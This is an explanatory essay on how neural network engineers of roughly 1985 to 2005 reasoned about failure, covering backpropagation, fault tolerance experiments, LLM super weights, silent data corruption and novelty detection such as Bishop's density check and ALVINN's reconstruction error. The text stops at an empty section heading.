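# How neural network practitioners thought about reliability and failure before deep learning

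## Neural networks and the meaning of failure around 1990

An artificial neural network is a program, or sometimes an electronic circuit, made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another. Its developers collect examples of inputs with the right outputs, and a training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until the network's outputs come close to the right ones. Nobody writes out the rule the network follows. The large AI systems of the 2020s work this way too, with billions of connections in many layers. This approach, called deep learning, took over the field in the 2010s.

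Between the mid-1980s and the mid-2000s, neural networks were tiny compared with today's. Most people who built them for practical use were engineers who wanted a network to do one specific job, such as keeping a vehicle on the road or spotting abnormal cells on a microscope slide. Mistakes in some of these jobs could injure people, so the engineers had to ask how a network fails and what would justify relying on one. Their answers differed, partly because they meant different things by failure.

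### How a network computes and learns

The standard network of the period was the multilayer perceptron. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the products and passes the sum *x* through a smooth S-shaped curve, typically *y* = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The units are arranged in layers. Inputs enter at one end and pass through one or more layers of "hidden" units, so named because the training examples don't specify their values, before the last layer gives the answer.

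For decades, the main obstacle for neural networks was training hidden units. In the 1960s Frank Rosenblatt proved that a single unit could learn certain simple distinctions by correcting its errors, and Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert then showed how much such a network could not do. Jain, Mao and Mohiuddin wrote in a 1996 tutorial that this led to a lull of almost 20 years. John Hopfield revived interest in 1982 with networks that settle into stored patterns. The larger change was backpropagation, a method for training hidden units. Paul Werbos proposed it first, others reinvented it several times, and Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) made it popular in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. Roth, in *Neural-Network Technology and Its Applications*, writes that special-purpose hardware and working demonstrations also led engineers to begin seeing networks as practical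 tools.

As a numerical example of backpropagation, a network might monitor a chemical reactor. It has two inputs, temperature and pressure; two hidden units, A and B; and one output, which should be near 1 when the reactor is overheating and near 0 otherwise. In one training example, the scaled temperature is 1.0, the scaled pressure is 0.5, and the correct output is 1.

Unit A has weights of 0.5 for temperature and 1.0 for pressure, so its sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, and the curve turns that into 0.73. Unit B has weights of −1.0 and 1.0, which give it a sum of −0.5 and a value of 0.38. The output unit gives A a weight of 1.0 and B a weight of −1.0. Its sum is 0.73 − 0.38 = 0.35, and its answer is 0.59, which is 0.41 too low.

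The calculation then runs backwards from the error *E*, which is half the squared difference between the network's answer and the right one. The chain rule of calculus gives the effect on *E* of a small change in the output unit's sum. It is the difference (−0.41) times the slope of the curve at that point (0.59 × 0.41 = 0.24), or −0.10. Multiplying −0.10 by the value that arrived along a connection gives the effect of changing that connection's weight. For each hidden unit, the procedure multiplies the same −0.10 by the weight connecting that unit to the output and by the slope of the unit's own curve. Each weight then changes in the direction that reduces the error, by an amount equal to its effect on the error times the step size, here 1.

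| Connection | Weight before | Effect on the error | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to output | 1.00 | −0.07 | 1.07 |
| B to output | −1.00 | −0.04 | −0.96 |
| Temperature to A | 0.50 | −0.02 | 0.52 |
| Pressure to A | 1.00 | −0.01 | 1.01 |
| Temperature to B | −1.00 | +0.02 | −1.02 |
| Pressure to B | 1.00 | +0.01 | 0.99 |

With the new weights the same input produces 0.61 instead of 0.59. Training consists of a great many such steps over all the examples.

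Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a pattern of six binary inputs was symmetrical about its middle. No single input carries any evidence of symmetry, so a network without hidden units cannot do the task. A network with two hidden units learned to do it after 1,425 passes through all 64 possible patterns. Each hidden unit gave mirrored inputs weights of equal size and opposite sign, and the sizes for the three mirrored pairs were in the ratio 1:2:4, so only symmetrical patterns cancelled to zero. A person can read this solution from the weights, which is seldom possible with networks trained on messier problems.

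The symmetry network was also trained on every possible input. This is almost never possible in practice, so generalisation, meaning performance on cases outside the training data, matters most. Another of the 1986 networks learned family relationships from 100 of 104 facts and then got the remaining four right, which was encouraging, but four cases are a small test.

A network can also overfit its training data. Measurements contain noise, and a network with more weights than it needs may reproduce that noise along with the underlying relation, so that it does well on the training examples and badly on new ones. Developers check for this with a separate set of test cases, but the check assumes that those cases come from the same source as the training data. Jain and colleagues report a 1992 comparison of more than 40 handwriting recognition systems, in which the best got over 98% of digits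 right but only about 87% of lower-case letters, partly because the lower-case test data differed significantly from the training data.

### Small networks, large hopes

Some networks of the period were small enough to draw on a sheet of paper. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* used a robot-arm network with four inputs, five hidden units and four outputs, which makes 40 connections if every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. At the larger end, Pomerleau's *ALVINN* described a network with roughly 37,000 connections that steered a van using a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels.

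In May 1994 NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) brought together 93 people from government, industry and universities to review the field. Medicine figured prominently in the resulting report, JPL's *A Decade of Neural Networks* (1994). A commercial product called Papnet screened cervical smears for cancer, a system for mammograms was about to enter service, and another firm was developing a classifier of brain-wave recordings for intensive care. AT&T had built a character reader for the US postal service. Process control in chemical plants was still a prospect, though participants considered it an "ideal" one. Four years later, Kosiński and Kozłowski's *Artificial Neural Networks* (1998) cited networks that set the parameters of chemical reactions and kept the reactions out of dangerous states. By then a cheque reader was also in commercial use, reading several million cheques a day according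 to LeCun, Bottou and colleagues' *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998). NASA later developed networks to help pilots control damaged aircraft.

A misread cheque costs money, and somebody can correct it. Where lives were at stake, as in flying aircraft, networks mostly gave advice to a person who made the decision. As late as 2003, Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, attributed this to the lack of any convincing safety argument. The JPL participants had also noticed that engineers were wary. They spoke of a "black box" syndrome, meaning that people did not understand how a network reached its decisions, and recommended better teaching and marketing. That seems too hopeful. Teaching can remove a prejudice against unfamiliar mathematics, but even an engineer who understands backpropagation very well cannot tell from 37,000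 weights what the network will do.

### Why ordinary software assurance did not fit

Software engineers already had a vocabulary for deciding when to trust a program. A specification states in advance what a system must and must not do. Verification checks that the system meets its specification, while validation checks that it does what its users need in its real setting. *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002) describes verification as "Build the Product Right" and validation as "Build the Right Product". If the writers of a brake controller's specification forgot about ice, the controller could pass verification and still fail validation.

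Certification is formal acceptance by an authority that a system is safe enough for a stated use. NASA's *Certification Processes for Safety-Critical and Mission-Critical Aerospace Software* (2003) defines it as a legal recognition that the software complies with requirements. Its purpose, according to *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011), is to assure society that using the system does not pose an unacceptable risk of harm. Evidence for certification may concern the product, such as test results, or how people built it.

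A joint project of Aston University and the safety assessors Lloyd's Register identified where a trained network fits this scheme poorly. Nabney, Paven and colleagues compared two ways of building a computer model of a marine engine in *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications*. In the conventional method, engineers work out the physics, turn it into equations and program the equations. In principle they need no engine, and a reviewer can check each piece of the program against the equation behind it. In the other method, engineers record data from a running engine and train a network to reproduce the relationships in the data.

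The network's developers cannot write a precise functional specification at the start because they do not know in advance how accurate the model will be. Nabney and colleagues advise using networks only for problems where an explicit algorithm is impossible or impractical, so anyone who could write the full specification would have little reason to use a network. The weights hold what is specific to the engine, and people find them much harder to interpret than source code. The training data in effect becomes part of the program, so an unrepresentative batch of recordings is as serious as a programming mistake, and few objective tests would reveal it.

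Others had found the same gap. Morgan and Austin (1995), in *Safety critical neural networks*, complained that networks lacked "rigid" specification methods, meaning ones that leave no room for misinterpretation. Paven (1996), in *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems*, wrote that there was no established method for validating and verifying systems containing networks.

The gap was narrower than these complaints suggest. The software that trains and runs a network is short and conventional, and Nabney and colleagues thought assessors could certify it by existing methods, as they would a compiler. Ordinary engineering also relies on measured data and rules of thumb. The designer of a linear controller for a real, nonlinear machine knows the theory holds only approximately and leaves a wide margin. Experts can also often give a partial specification when they cannot give a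 complete one. A chemist who has no formula for the right valve setting under all conditions can still say that the valve must never close above a certain pressure.

Nabney and colleagues went further and suggested that the statistical character of networks might be an advantage, since safety cases usually set limits on the probability of failure. Testing can show that a network meets modest limits. If it makes no errors on 10,000 independent test cases, its developers can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1 in 3,300. But Kosiński and Kozłowski wanted networks in control systems to approach the level usual in aircraft, which is less than one critical failure in a billion hours (about 114,000 years) of operation. No plausible amount of testing could show that a network meets a limit this strict, so engineers would need some other kind of argument.

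### Six things that failure could mean

The reactor network from the worked example, enlarged a little, can go wrong in each of the ways that concerned practitioners.

- The hardware breaks. One memory cell sticks at zero, the weight stored there vanishes, and the alarm comes late.
- The input is unfamiliar. The plant switches to a new raw material, and the sensors give combinations of readings that the training data never contained. The network still produces a number, and the number looks like any other.
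- The output is wrong but looks confident. The readings are of a familiar kind and the reactor is overheating, yet the network puts the chance of overheating at 2%.
- Nobody can say why the network gave its output. The alarm sounds and the operator has to decide whether to shut down an expensive process. The alarm may well be correct, but the operator has no reasons to weigh.
- Later learning spoils a working network. Its weights go on adjusting through months of steady running, and it loses the response to a cold start that it once had.
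- The network has learned a pattern other than the intended one. Every overheating incident in the records happened in a vessel whose pressure gauge reads slightly high, and the network has learned to recognise the gauge. It does very well on test cases from the same records.

These problems can coincide, and unfamiliar inputs are a common cause of confident errors, but the remedies differ. A detector of unfamiliar readings will not catch the faulty gauge, because the gauge's readings match those in the training data. Spare units may protect against a dead memory cell, but they will also preserve any wrong pattern the network has learned.

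Practitioners made some of these distinctions themselves. Kurd and Kelly proposed separate safety goals for a network: it should compute the right function, preserve what it already does correctly as it learns, tolerate faulty inputs, and never produce a hazardous output. They treated the ability to analyse a network's inner workings as a means to these goals, since an engineer who cannot see how a network behaves will struggle to find its hazards. Jain and colleagues used the established name, the stability-plasticity dilemma, for the conflict between learning new things and keeping old ones.

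In present-day AI research, alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A system with sound hardware and excellent test results is still misaligned if it pursues something else.

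## Fault tolerance: whether a damaged network keeps working

Many engineers expected neural networks to survive broken hardware better than other kinds of failure. They reasoned from the brain, where cells die throughout life without noticeably affecting walking or understanding speech. An artificial network also spreads its work over many simple units, so it should be able to lose a few just as harmlessly. *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks* (Mehrotra, Mohan and Ranka, 1994) offered another analogy, the hologram, in which damage to a small part makes the whole picture slightly worse but doesn't erase any single piece of it. Engineers called this expected behaviour graceful degradation.

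Some treated it as established. May and Hammerstrom (1988), who were working on networks built across a whole silicon wafer, took it as a premise when they simulated manufacturing faults. Segee (1992), in *Characterizing and improving the fault tolerance of artificial neural networks*, quotes a typical claim from the year before: "Neural networks are extremely fault tolerant and degrade gracefully." The question had practical weight because many designers planned to build networks as circuits, with a memory cell for each weight and an amplifier for each unit. If a few dead cells did no harm, manufacturers could use imperfect chips, and a network could go on working in a spacecraft that nobody could repair. (NASA's later flight-control networks dealt with damage to the aircraft, which is a different problem.)

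### Ways to break a network

To test the claim, researchers needed a fault model, which specifies which part breaks and what value it then takes. A lost weight becomes zero, as if the connection had been cut. A saturated weight sticks at the largest positive or negative value the hardware can store. A stuck unit gives the same output whatever its inputs, usually zero or its maximum. Mehrotra and colleagues also studied weights and units that drift towards zero or change at random. They did not count noisy input data as a fault, because a network can handle noise well and still fail when a part breaks.

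A small example shows how much fault tolerance depends on the fault model. An alarm network has six hidden units that each output 1 when a reactor is overheating and 0 otherwise. In a concentrated version, the output unit gives hidden unit A a weight of 6 and the other five a weight of 0. In a distributed version, all six have a weight of 1. Both versions subtract 3 from the weighted sum before applying the S-shaped curve, so they output 0.95 when the reactor is overheating and 0.05 otherwise. The hardware can store weights between −10 and 10, and the fault always affects unit A or its weight.

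| Fault | Concentrated: overheating / normal | Distributed: overheating / normal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.95 / 0.05 |
| Weight lost | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.88 / 0.05 |
| Unit stuck at 1 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 0.12 |
| Weight stuck at −10 | 0.00 / 0.05 | 0.00 / 0.05 |

Spreading the work across hidden units protects the alarm against a lost weight or a stuck unit, but not against a weight stuck at −10, which outweighs the other five connections together. With weights of 1 and a threshold at half the full sum, the network would need at least 23 hidden units to keep the alarm above 0.5 after that fault.

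Testing the intact networks could not reveal any difference between the two versions. *Fault-tolerance characteristics of neural networks* also showed, by corrupting stored weights, that networks that compute the same function can differ significantly in reliability once the hardware fails. The result also depends on which weight the tester breaks. Five of the six output weights in the concentrated version are already zero, so removing one at random will usually do no damage. Segee warned that such idle weights improve a network's average score, and therefore looked for the most damaging fault.

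### What the experiments found

The most encouraging result came from NASA's Langley Research Center. Protzel, Palumbo and Arras (1989), in *Fault-Tolerance of a Neural Network Solving the Traveling Salesman Problem*, simulated a network that looks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. It is not a multilayer perceptron, and nobody trains it. For *n* cities it has a grid of *n*² units, one for each pairing of a city with a position in the tour, and the units push one another up and down until one is active in each row and each column. Protzel and colleagues scored a tour of length *l* as

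*q* = (*l*<sub>average</sub> − *l*) / (*l*<sub>average</sub> − *l*<sub>best</sub>),

which is 1 for the best known tour and 0 for an average random one. Undamaged networks scored between 0.81 and 0.84 on average for 10, 20 and 30 cities.

The researchers then fixed up to 13 units at zero or at their maximum output. Only three of more than 4,000 runs failed to produce a valid tour. Units stuck at zero made almost no difference and sometimes improved the tour. This surprised the researchers so much that they used a second simulator to check for software errors. Units stuck at the maximum did more harm, because each one forces a particular city into a particular position.

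Much of this tolerance probably comes from the way the problem is coded, as Protzel and colleagues suggested. A tour can start at any city and run in either direction, so the grid can represent the same 30-city tour in 60 ways, and a network with a dead unit can settle into one that doesn't need that unit. They also never placed two faults in the same row or column, because two units stuck at the maximum there make a valid tour impossible. They stated this restriction, but it matters more than they suggested. If five faults fall at random on the 30-city grid, about half of all placements put two of them in the same row or column. With 13 faults, more than 99% do, so the results for many units stuck at the maximum apply only to rare placements.

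In the same year, Carter, Rudolph and Nucci reported a deliberately harsh test in *Operational Fault Tolerance of CMAC Networks*. CMAC, a network popular for controlling robot arms, works much like a lookup table. Each input activates a fixed number of stored weights, and the output is their sum. Neighbouring inputs share many of their weights, so activating more weights per input makes the network generalise more widely from each training example. Carter and colleagues trained networks of 250 weights to reproduce one cycle of a sine wave, with 4, 8 or 16 weights active at a time. They then removed the largest weights first or, in separate runs, saturated the smallest first.

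Wider generalisation, in which more weights share each output, made lost weights less harmful but saturated weights more harmful. If four weights contribute equally to a correct output of 0.8, losing one leaves 0.6. If sixteen do, losing one leaves 0.75. A weight stuck at 2 adds nearly 2 to the output in either case, but with sixteen active weights it corrupts the output for about four times as many neighbouring inputs. Carter and colleagues also pointed out that the average error over all inputs can be small even when the output is badly wrong in one narrow region, which a robot arm may well have to pass through.

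Segee's dissertation gave the strongest evidence against the claim that a damaged network keeps working, because it tested the multilayer perceptron. The network had 100 hidden units and learned the sine function between −6 and 6 from 30 examples. Segee then set the weights to zero one at a time and measured the typical (root-mean-square) error. Losing the most important weight raised the error by between 1.4 and 2.8, depending on the variant of backpropagation used in training. In every case the damaged network did worse than one that always answered zero, which would have had an error of 0.71.

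Segee started with a network of 100 units fitting a simple sine curve and removed the least useful ones during training until only 30 were left. This made the network neither more nor less tolerant of faults, because the other 70 units had been idle and idle units do not compensate for a failed one. Segee traced the network's fragility to large weights whose contributions cancel, so when one disappears, nothing offsets the other. A different design, in which each unit responds only to inputs near its own centre, was far more robust on the same task. It lost that advantage when Segee made each unit's response four times as wide, since the broad curves again had to cancel one another to fit the sine.

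Mehrotra and colleagues found that the failure of one unit was catastrophic in Rumelhart and colleagues' network for recognising symmetrical patterns, even in versions with extra hidden units. Clay and Sequin (1991), in *Limiting fault-induced output errors in ANNs*, found that a hidden unit can fail in ways that do much more harm than simply producing no output. Nijhuis and Spaaenenburg (1989), in *Fault tolerance of neural associative memories*, concluded that fault tolerance depended heavily on the type of fault assumed and the information stored.

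There was also evidence for graceful degradation. Mehrotra and colleagues cited a proof by Venkatesh that associative memories, which recall a stored pattern from part of it, lose capacity gradually when connections fail at random, as long as each of the *n* units keeps roughly log *n* of its connections. But they pointed out that this result is an average, and that losing many connections to one crucial unit can still do serious harm. The proof is useful to a chip manufacturer who expects scattered defects and can discard the worst chips, but of little use to someone who must show that no single fault will disable a brake controller.

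### Training and building for tolerance

Since ordinary training does nothing to spread the work, several groups changed the training. One method adds noise to the weights. At each step the procedure multiplies every weight *w*<sub>i</sub> by a random factor close to 1, with variance *σ*², and trains the network to do well anyway. For small noise, the average error is approximately

*E* + (*σ*²/2) Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>² ∂²*E*/∂*w*<sub>i</sub>²,

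where *E* is the error without noise. The extra term is large wherever a big weight sits at a point where the error curves sharply upwards, so training moves away from such solutions. In the alarm example, 10% noise makes the sum in the concentrated version vary by about 0.6, against about 0.24 in the distributed version. Murray and Edwards (1994), in *Enhanced MLP Performance and Fault Tolerance Resulting from Synaptic Weight Noise During Training*, reported that the method improved generalisation as well.

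A cruder method is to simulate faults during training. Segee, following a proposal by Séquin, disabled a few randomly chosen units at each training example so that no unit could become indispensable. Disabling 20 of the 100 units at a time reduced the worst damage from losing a single weight at least tenfold, but the undamaged network fitted the sine less accurately. Deep learning researchers later adopted almost the same procedure, called dropout, mainly to prevent overfitting.

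Neither method prepares a network for every fault. Training with small random changes to the weights prepares it poorly for a weight stuck at its extreme, and Piuri (2001), in *Analysis of Fault Tolerance in Artificial Neural Networks*, objected that digital hardware often produces large errors. Piuri also retrained a network after it was damaged, which reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

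The conventional alternative is replication. An engineer can copy a hidden unit and divide its outgoing weights among the copies, which leaves the network's function unchanged and makes each copy less critical. In *Complete and Partial Fault Tolerance of Feedforward Neural Nets* (1995), Phatak and Koren proved that protecting a network against every possible single fault takes at least threefold redundancy, and found that most problems need considerably more. For complete protection, it was usually best to build three whole networks and take a majority vote, as engineers already did with ordinary computers. They also found that networks had good partial tolerance without added copies, and that the first extra copy brought the largest gain. Some of the tolerance that looked natural may also have come from replication. *Operational fault tolerance of the ADAM neural network system* (Bolt, 1991)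 found that one associative memory withstood faults in much the same way as a set of voting modules.

Identical copies of a network repeat its mistakes, so Hansen and Salamon, in *Neural Network Ensembles* (1990), proposed voting among separately trained networks, which can correct some wrong answers as well as hardware faults. If three networks are each wrong on 10% of cases and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. But networks trained on the same examples tend to find the same cases difficult. If half of each network's errors fall on cases that all three get wrong, and the rest are independent, the majority is wrong on 5.8%. With training records like those with the faulty pressure gauge, all three networks may learn to recognise the gauge and give the same answer.

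The original claim holds only in a fairly modest form. Networks often tolerate small or scattered damage, and suitable training or replication can make them tolerate more. But tolerance depends on the network's particular weights and on the fault model, so an engineer who needs it has to test for it.

### Large models and silent errors

According to *FTSET*, a paper on a software tool for measuring fault tolerance, researchers discussed the subject until 1994 and then mostly ignored it, as attention moved away from purpose-built hardware. Large language models have renewed interest in fault tolerance, and they show the old contrast between average and worst-case damage in an extreme form.

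Large pretrained networks tolerate a great deal of damage on average. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites evidence that developers can remove 30–50% of such a network's weights without retraining it. Developers also routinely round weights to eight bits or fewer to save memory, although a few unusually large internal values need special handling.

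Yet a few weights can be indispensable. When Subramanian and colleagues set one particular weight to zero in Mistral-7B, which has about seven billion weights, its accuracy on a four-choice science test fell from 80% to 26%, about the same as guessing. *BERT Busters* (2021) had found that disabling certain weights, fewer than 0.001% of the total, severely harmed an earlier language model, while disabling the same number at random did almost no harm. Enlarging a weight can do as much harm as removing one. *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023) found that multiplying a single weight in LLaMA2-13B by four made the model produce nonsense.

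The critical parts of a model are hard to find. In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues removed the largest weights from the layers where critical ones usually lie, with no measurable effect. This does not show that those models are robust. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the units that react most to disturbed input, and found that silencing four was enough to ruin versions of two of the same models. The collapse is often abrupt. When a 70-billion-parameter model was asked for the capital of France, the probability of "Paris" was 74% with one critical unit silenced, 46% with two and 0.0005% with three. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports a similar threshold for corrupted weights. When eight rows of one matrix in a 27-billion-parameter model were overwritten, the model stayed about as accurate at either of two moderate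 strengths of corruption, but at the strongest it could not solve any of 64 problems.

A fault in a memory chip can cause either kind of damage. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, flipping the last bit of 0.5 changes the value to about 0.504, while flipping the first bit of the exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The second error is like the saturated weight of 1989, but much larger.

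*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes silent data corruption as hardware faults that a system's own error detection misses. During training, the effects range from harmless noise to a run that stops making progress. A wrong result can also enter the weights and stay there. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that the training error could remain similar while the weights drifted towards a different solution, so a normal-looking training curve is weak evidence that the chips were sound.

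Altenbernd and colleagues watch for suspicious weight updates and repeat the latest training step when they find one. They tested this method on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) first mapped where faults do lasting harm. The forward calculation was vulnerable in the part that determines how strongly each word draws on the others. In the backward calculation, the size of the numbers mattered more than the location of the fault. They then repeated only the vulnerable forward calculations and added some checks and rescaling that took little compute. In two models of about a billion parameters or fewer, this kept training close to how it would have gone without faults and increased running time by 1.65% to 6.76%.

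## Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Even when its hardware works, a network can receive an input unlike anything in its training data. It will still produce an output, because its arithmetic works on any numbers. Vasconcelos (1995), in *An Investigation of Feedforward Neural Networks*, retells a thought experiment by Smieja and Mühlenbein called the dog-paw test. A network reads digits that people write on an electronic pad, and a dog puts its paw on the pad while it is unattended. The system should reject the paw, but ordinary training doesn't make it do so, and it may classify the paw as an 8. Engineers of the period called this problem novelty detection, and researchers now call it out-of-distribution detection.

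### Why a network answers anything

Vasconcelos traced the problem to what each unit computes. The weighted sum divides the input space in two along a flat boundary, and the S-shaped curve pushes the unit's output towards 0 on one side and towards 1 on the other. The output becomes more extreme the further an input lies from the boundary, even if no training example is nearby. Training places these boundaries between the classes, where they reduce the error. Adding boundaries around the outside of the data would not reduce it further. Vasconcelos trained networks on clusters of points in a plane and then tested them across the whole plane. The networks rejected almost no points except those in the gaps between clusters, and gave confident answers for points at the far edges.

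The reactor network from the worked example does the same. Before its training step, it gave 0.59 for a real case of overheating with a scaled temperature of 1.0. If the thermometer breaks and sends an impossible reading of 100, hidden unit A goes to 1, unit B goes to 0, and the output rises to 0.73, a firmer answer than the network gave for the real case.

Backpropagation can also search for such inputs. Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, kept a network's weights fixed and adjusted its input instead. The procedure starts with an arbitrary pattern and a desired answer, such as "this is an 8". It traces the output error back through the layers, as in training, but continues to the input values and changes them repeatedly until the network gives the desired answer. Different starting patterns lead to different results, so there are many inputs for each answer.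 Linden and Kindermann proposed the method partly as a test of reliability, and showed that a network could accept completely random patterns as confidently as genuine examples. When Vasconcelos inverted a network trained on digits from British postcodes, the images it accepted were badly deformed, and many were hard to recognise as numerals. Because the procedure searches for these images, it shows that they exist but not how often a real camera or sensor would produce one.

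An obvious remedy is to train the network to reject examples of nonsense. Linden and Kindermann suggested this, and Bromley and Denker used it in *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"* (1993). Vasconcelos tested the method by training networks on 1,000 handwritten digits, with or without random patterns as rubbish, and then giving them 7,800 handwritten letters, which they should have rejected. The networks accepted an input only if the highest output beat all the others by a set margin. With a margin of 0.45, the ordinary network rejected 46% of the letters and the network trained with rubbish rejected 56%. With a margin of 0.65, the ordinary network did slightly better, at 64% against 60%. Letters are a harsh test, since nobody can tell a handwritten O from a zero without context. Still, the uneven results suggest that the method works only as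 far as the rubbish in training resembles the unfamiliar inputs that turn up later, and nobody can supply examples of all of those in advance.

### Measuring familiarity by density

An engineer can also recognise unfamiliar inputs by describing the familiar ones, without collecting examples of the unfamiliar. A traditional rule is that interpolation, or working within the range of the data, is safe and extrapolation beyond it is not. One could therefore draw a boundary around the training inputs, like a rubber band stretched around pins in a board, and distrust anything outside it. Courrieu proposed a method of this kind in 1993. But the boundary may enclose large regions that contain no training inputs, and the network has learned nothing about those regions either.

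The mathematics of training explains why density is a better guide. With plenty of data, the average squared error that training reduces is approximately

∫ (*y*(*x*) − *t*(*x*))² *p*(*x*) d*x* + noise,

where *y*(*x*) is the network's output for input *x*, *t*(*x*) is the average right answer for that input, and *p*(*x*) is the density of the training inputs around it. Where *p*(*x*) is close to zero, the output can be badly wrong at almost no cost in training. It makes no difference whether the empty region lies inside or outside the boundary.

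Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, turned this into a check that runs alongside the network without changing it. The engineer first estimates *p*(*x*) from the training inputs alone and chooses a threshold. In use, the system calculates *p*(*x*) for each new input and flags the network's output as unreliable if the density falls below the threshold. According to Vasconcelos, Bishop estimated the density with Parzen windows, a method that centres a small bell curve on every training example and averages the curves.

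Suppose a reactor has two normal operating modes, and the training data contain six temperatures: 180, 190, 200, 300, 310 and 320 °C. Each gets a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 °C, and the threshold is 0.001.

| New reading | Inside the training range? | Density *p*(*x*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 195 °C | Yes | 0.014 | Accept |
| 250 °C | Yes | 0.00000005 | Flag |
| 330 °C | No | 0.005 | Accept |
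| 340 °C | No | 0.00098 | Flag |

A range check would accept 250 °C and reject 330 °C. The density check sensibly does the opposite, because 330 °C is close to several examples and 250 °C is 50 degrees from the nearest. But the result depends on the width of the curves. With a standard deviation of 40 °C, the density at 250 °C rises to 0.0033, not far below the 0.0049 at 195 °C, and the gap between the two modes almost disappears.

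Bishop demonstrated the procedure on pipelines that carry oil, water and gas together. Separating the three on an offshore platform is expensive, so operators send the mixture ashore and need to measure how much of it is oil, both to manage the reservoir and to work out payment when the oil is sold. *Multiphase Flow Monitoring in Oil Pipelines* (1995) explains that such systems are often difficult or impossible to model from first principles, but that a network can learn from labelled measurements. Bishop used this task to study how the reliability of a network's outputs depends on the novelty of its inputs. The task suits this purpose because a well's output changes over the years, so a network trained on today's mixture will eventually be given a different one.

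Choosing the threshold is harder than calculating the density. In 1993 Smyth, in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, described a monitor for the pointing system of a 34-metre antenna that JPL used to track spacecraft. A network distinguished normal running from three common faults. Thousands of rarer faults were possible, far too many to train on, so Smyth added an "unknown" state and calculated its probability with Bayes' rule:

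*P*(unknown | *x*) = *p*(*x* | unknown) *P*(unknown) / [*p*(*x* | unknown) *P*(unknown) + *p*(*x* | known) *P*(known)].

The density *p*(*x* | known) comes from the training data, but the designer has to specify how often unknown states occur and what readings they produce. Smyth assumed that in an unknown state all readings within certain bounds were equally likely. If a reactor spends 1% of its time in unknown states, with temperatures spread evenly from 0 to 500 °C, a reading of 250 °C has a 99.8% probability of coming from one of them, and a reading of 340 °C has only a 2% probability. The formula therefore accepts 340 °C, which the threshold of 0.001 flagged. The formula also amounts to a threshold, but it follows from assumptions engineers can debate. Smyth conceded that choosing a density for data of unknown origin is "basically ill-posed".

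In the antenna test, Smyth introduced known faults at set times, but the monitor with the density model also reported an unknown state between the eighth and tenth minutes, when nobody had introduced a fault. The sensor records showed large disturbances of unknown origin, so the report no longer looked like a false alarm. Without the density model, the system also detected a problem but labelled it as one of the known faults, which could have sent an engineer to repair the wrong part. Smyth thought medical diagnosis systems in real use should always include a novelty check, though at least one sleep-monitoring product lacked one.

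Other groups used density models to find unusual vibrations in jet engines and to detect epileptic seizures. *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection* (Roberts and Tarassenko, 1994) reported the seizure detection. The approach appealed to engineers because it needs no examples of failure. *A survey of outlier detection methodologies* (Hodge and Austin, 2004) remarked that it would be extremely costly to sabotage an aircraft engine just to record what happens. It also noted a drawback, that the training data must cover the full range of normal behaviour.

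### How ALVINN judged its own reliability

Smyth's density model used only two of the twelve available measurements, because density models work poorly with many inputs. ALVINN, the network that steered a van from a camera image, had 960 inputs. Pomerleau's *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* (1992) described a measure of familiarity that used the driving network's own hidden units.

ALVINN had far fewer hidden units than inputs, so they could not record every detail of an image. Training led them to encode features that recurred and mattered for steering, such as the position of the road's edges and lane markings. Pomerleau added a second set of 960 output units and trained the network to redraw the camera image on them while it learned to steer. The hidden units hold enough information to redraw a familiar road but not one with a different number of lanes, so the redrawn image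 of the unfamiliar road comes out wrong.

Pomerleau measured the match between the original image *I* and the redrawn image *R* by their correlation,

*ρ* = (mean of *IR* − mean of *I* × mean of *R*) / (*σ*<sub>I</sub> *σ*<sub>R</sub>),

where *IR* multiplies the two images point by point and each *σ* is the standard deviation of the brightness values in one image. A value of 1 means a perfect match. Adding up the differences between the two images would have penalised a redrawn image that was merely brighter or had more contrast, which could happen on a familiar road. Correlation ignores both. The reconstruction error is 1 − *ρ*.

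The main test covered a quarter of a mile that began as a single-lane path and became a two-lane street. The network had learned to drive on single-lane roads. Pomerleau compared its steering with a person's at each point and found a correlation of 0.92 between the steering error and the reconstruction error. Both errors were low on the path and high on the street, and that alone produces a high correlation. The test provides less evidence about whether the reconstruction error would reveal a bad steering decision on a road that looks familiar.

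Pomerleau used this signal to control the van, which drove faster when the reconstruction was good and slower when it was poor. If the map showed a junction ahead, a sharp rise in the reconstruction error helped confirm that the van had reached it. Several networks, each trained on one type of road, could also run at the same time, and the one that reconstructed the image best steered the van. With this method, the van drove itself on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour. Because each network has its own reconstruction error, the errors can also show that none of the networks suits the current road, which a method that only ranks them cannot do.

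Pomerleau cautioned that the method works because the network has few hidden units and learns a narrow range of situations. A larger or more broadly trained network might reconstruct unfamiliar scenes well too. Reconstructing the image also forces the hidden units to encode details irrelevant to steering, which could make the steering worse, although this had not happened in the tests. Using separate hidden units for the two tasks would avoid this conflict, but might weaken the link between poor reconstruction and poor steering. Nobody had yet tried the method outside driving.

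### Where novelty checks fail

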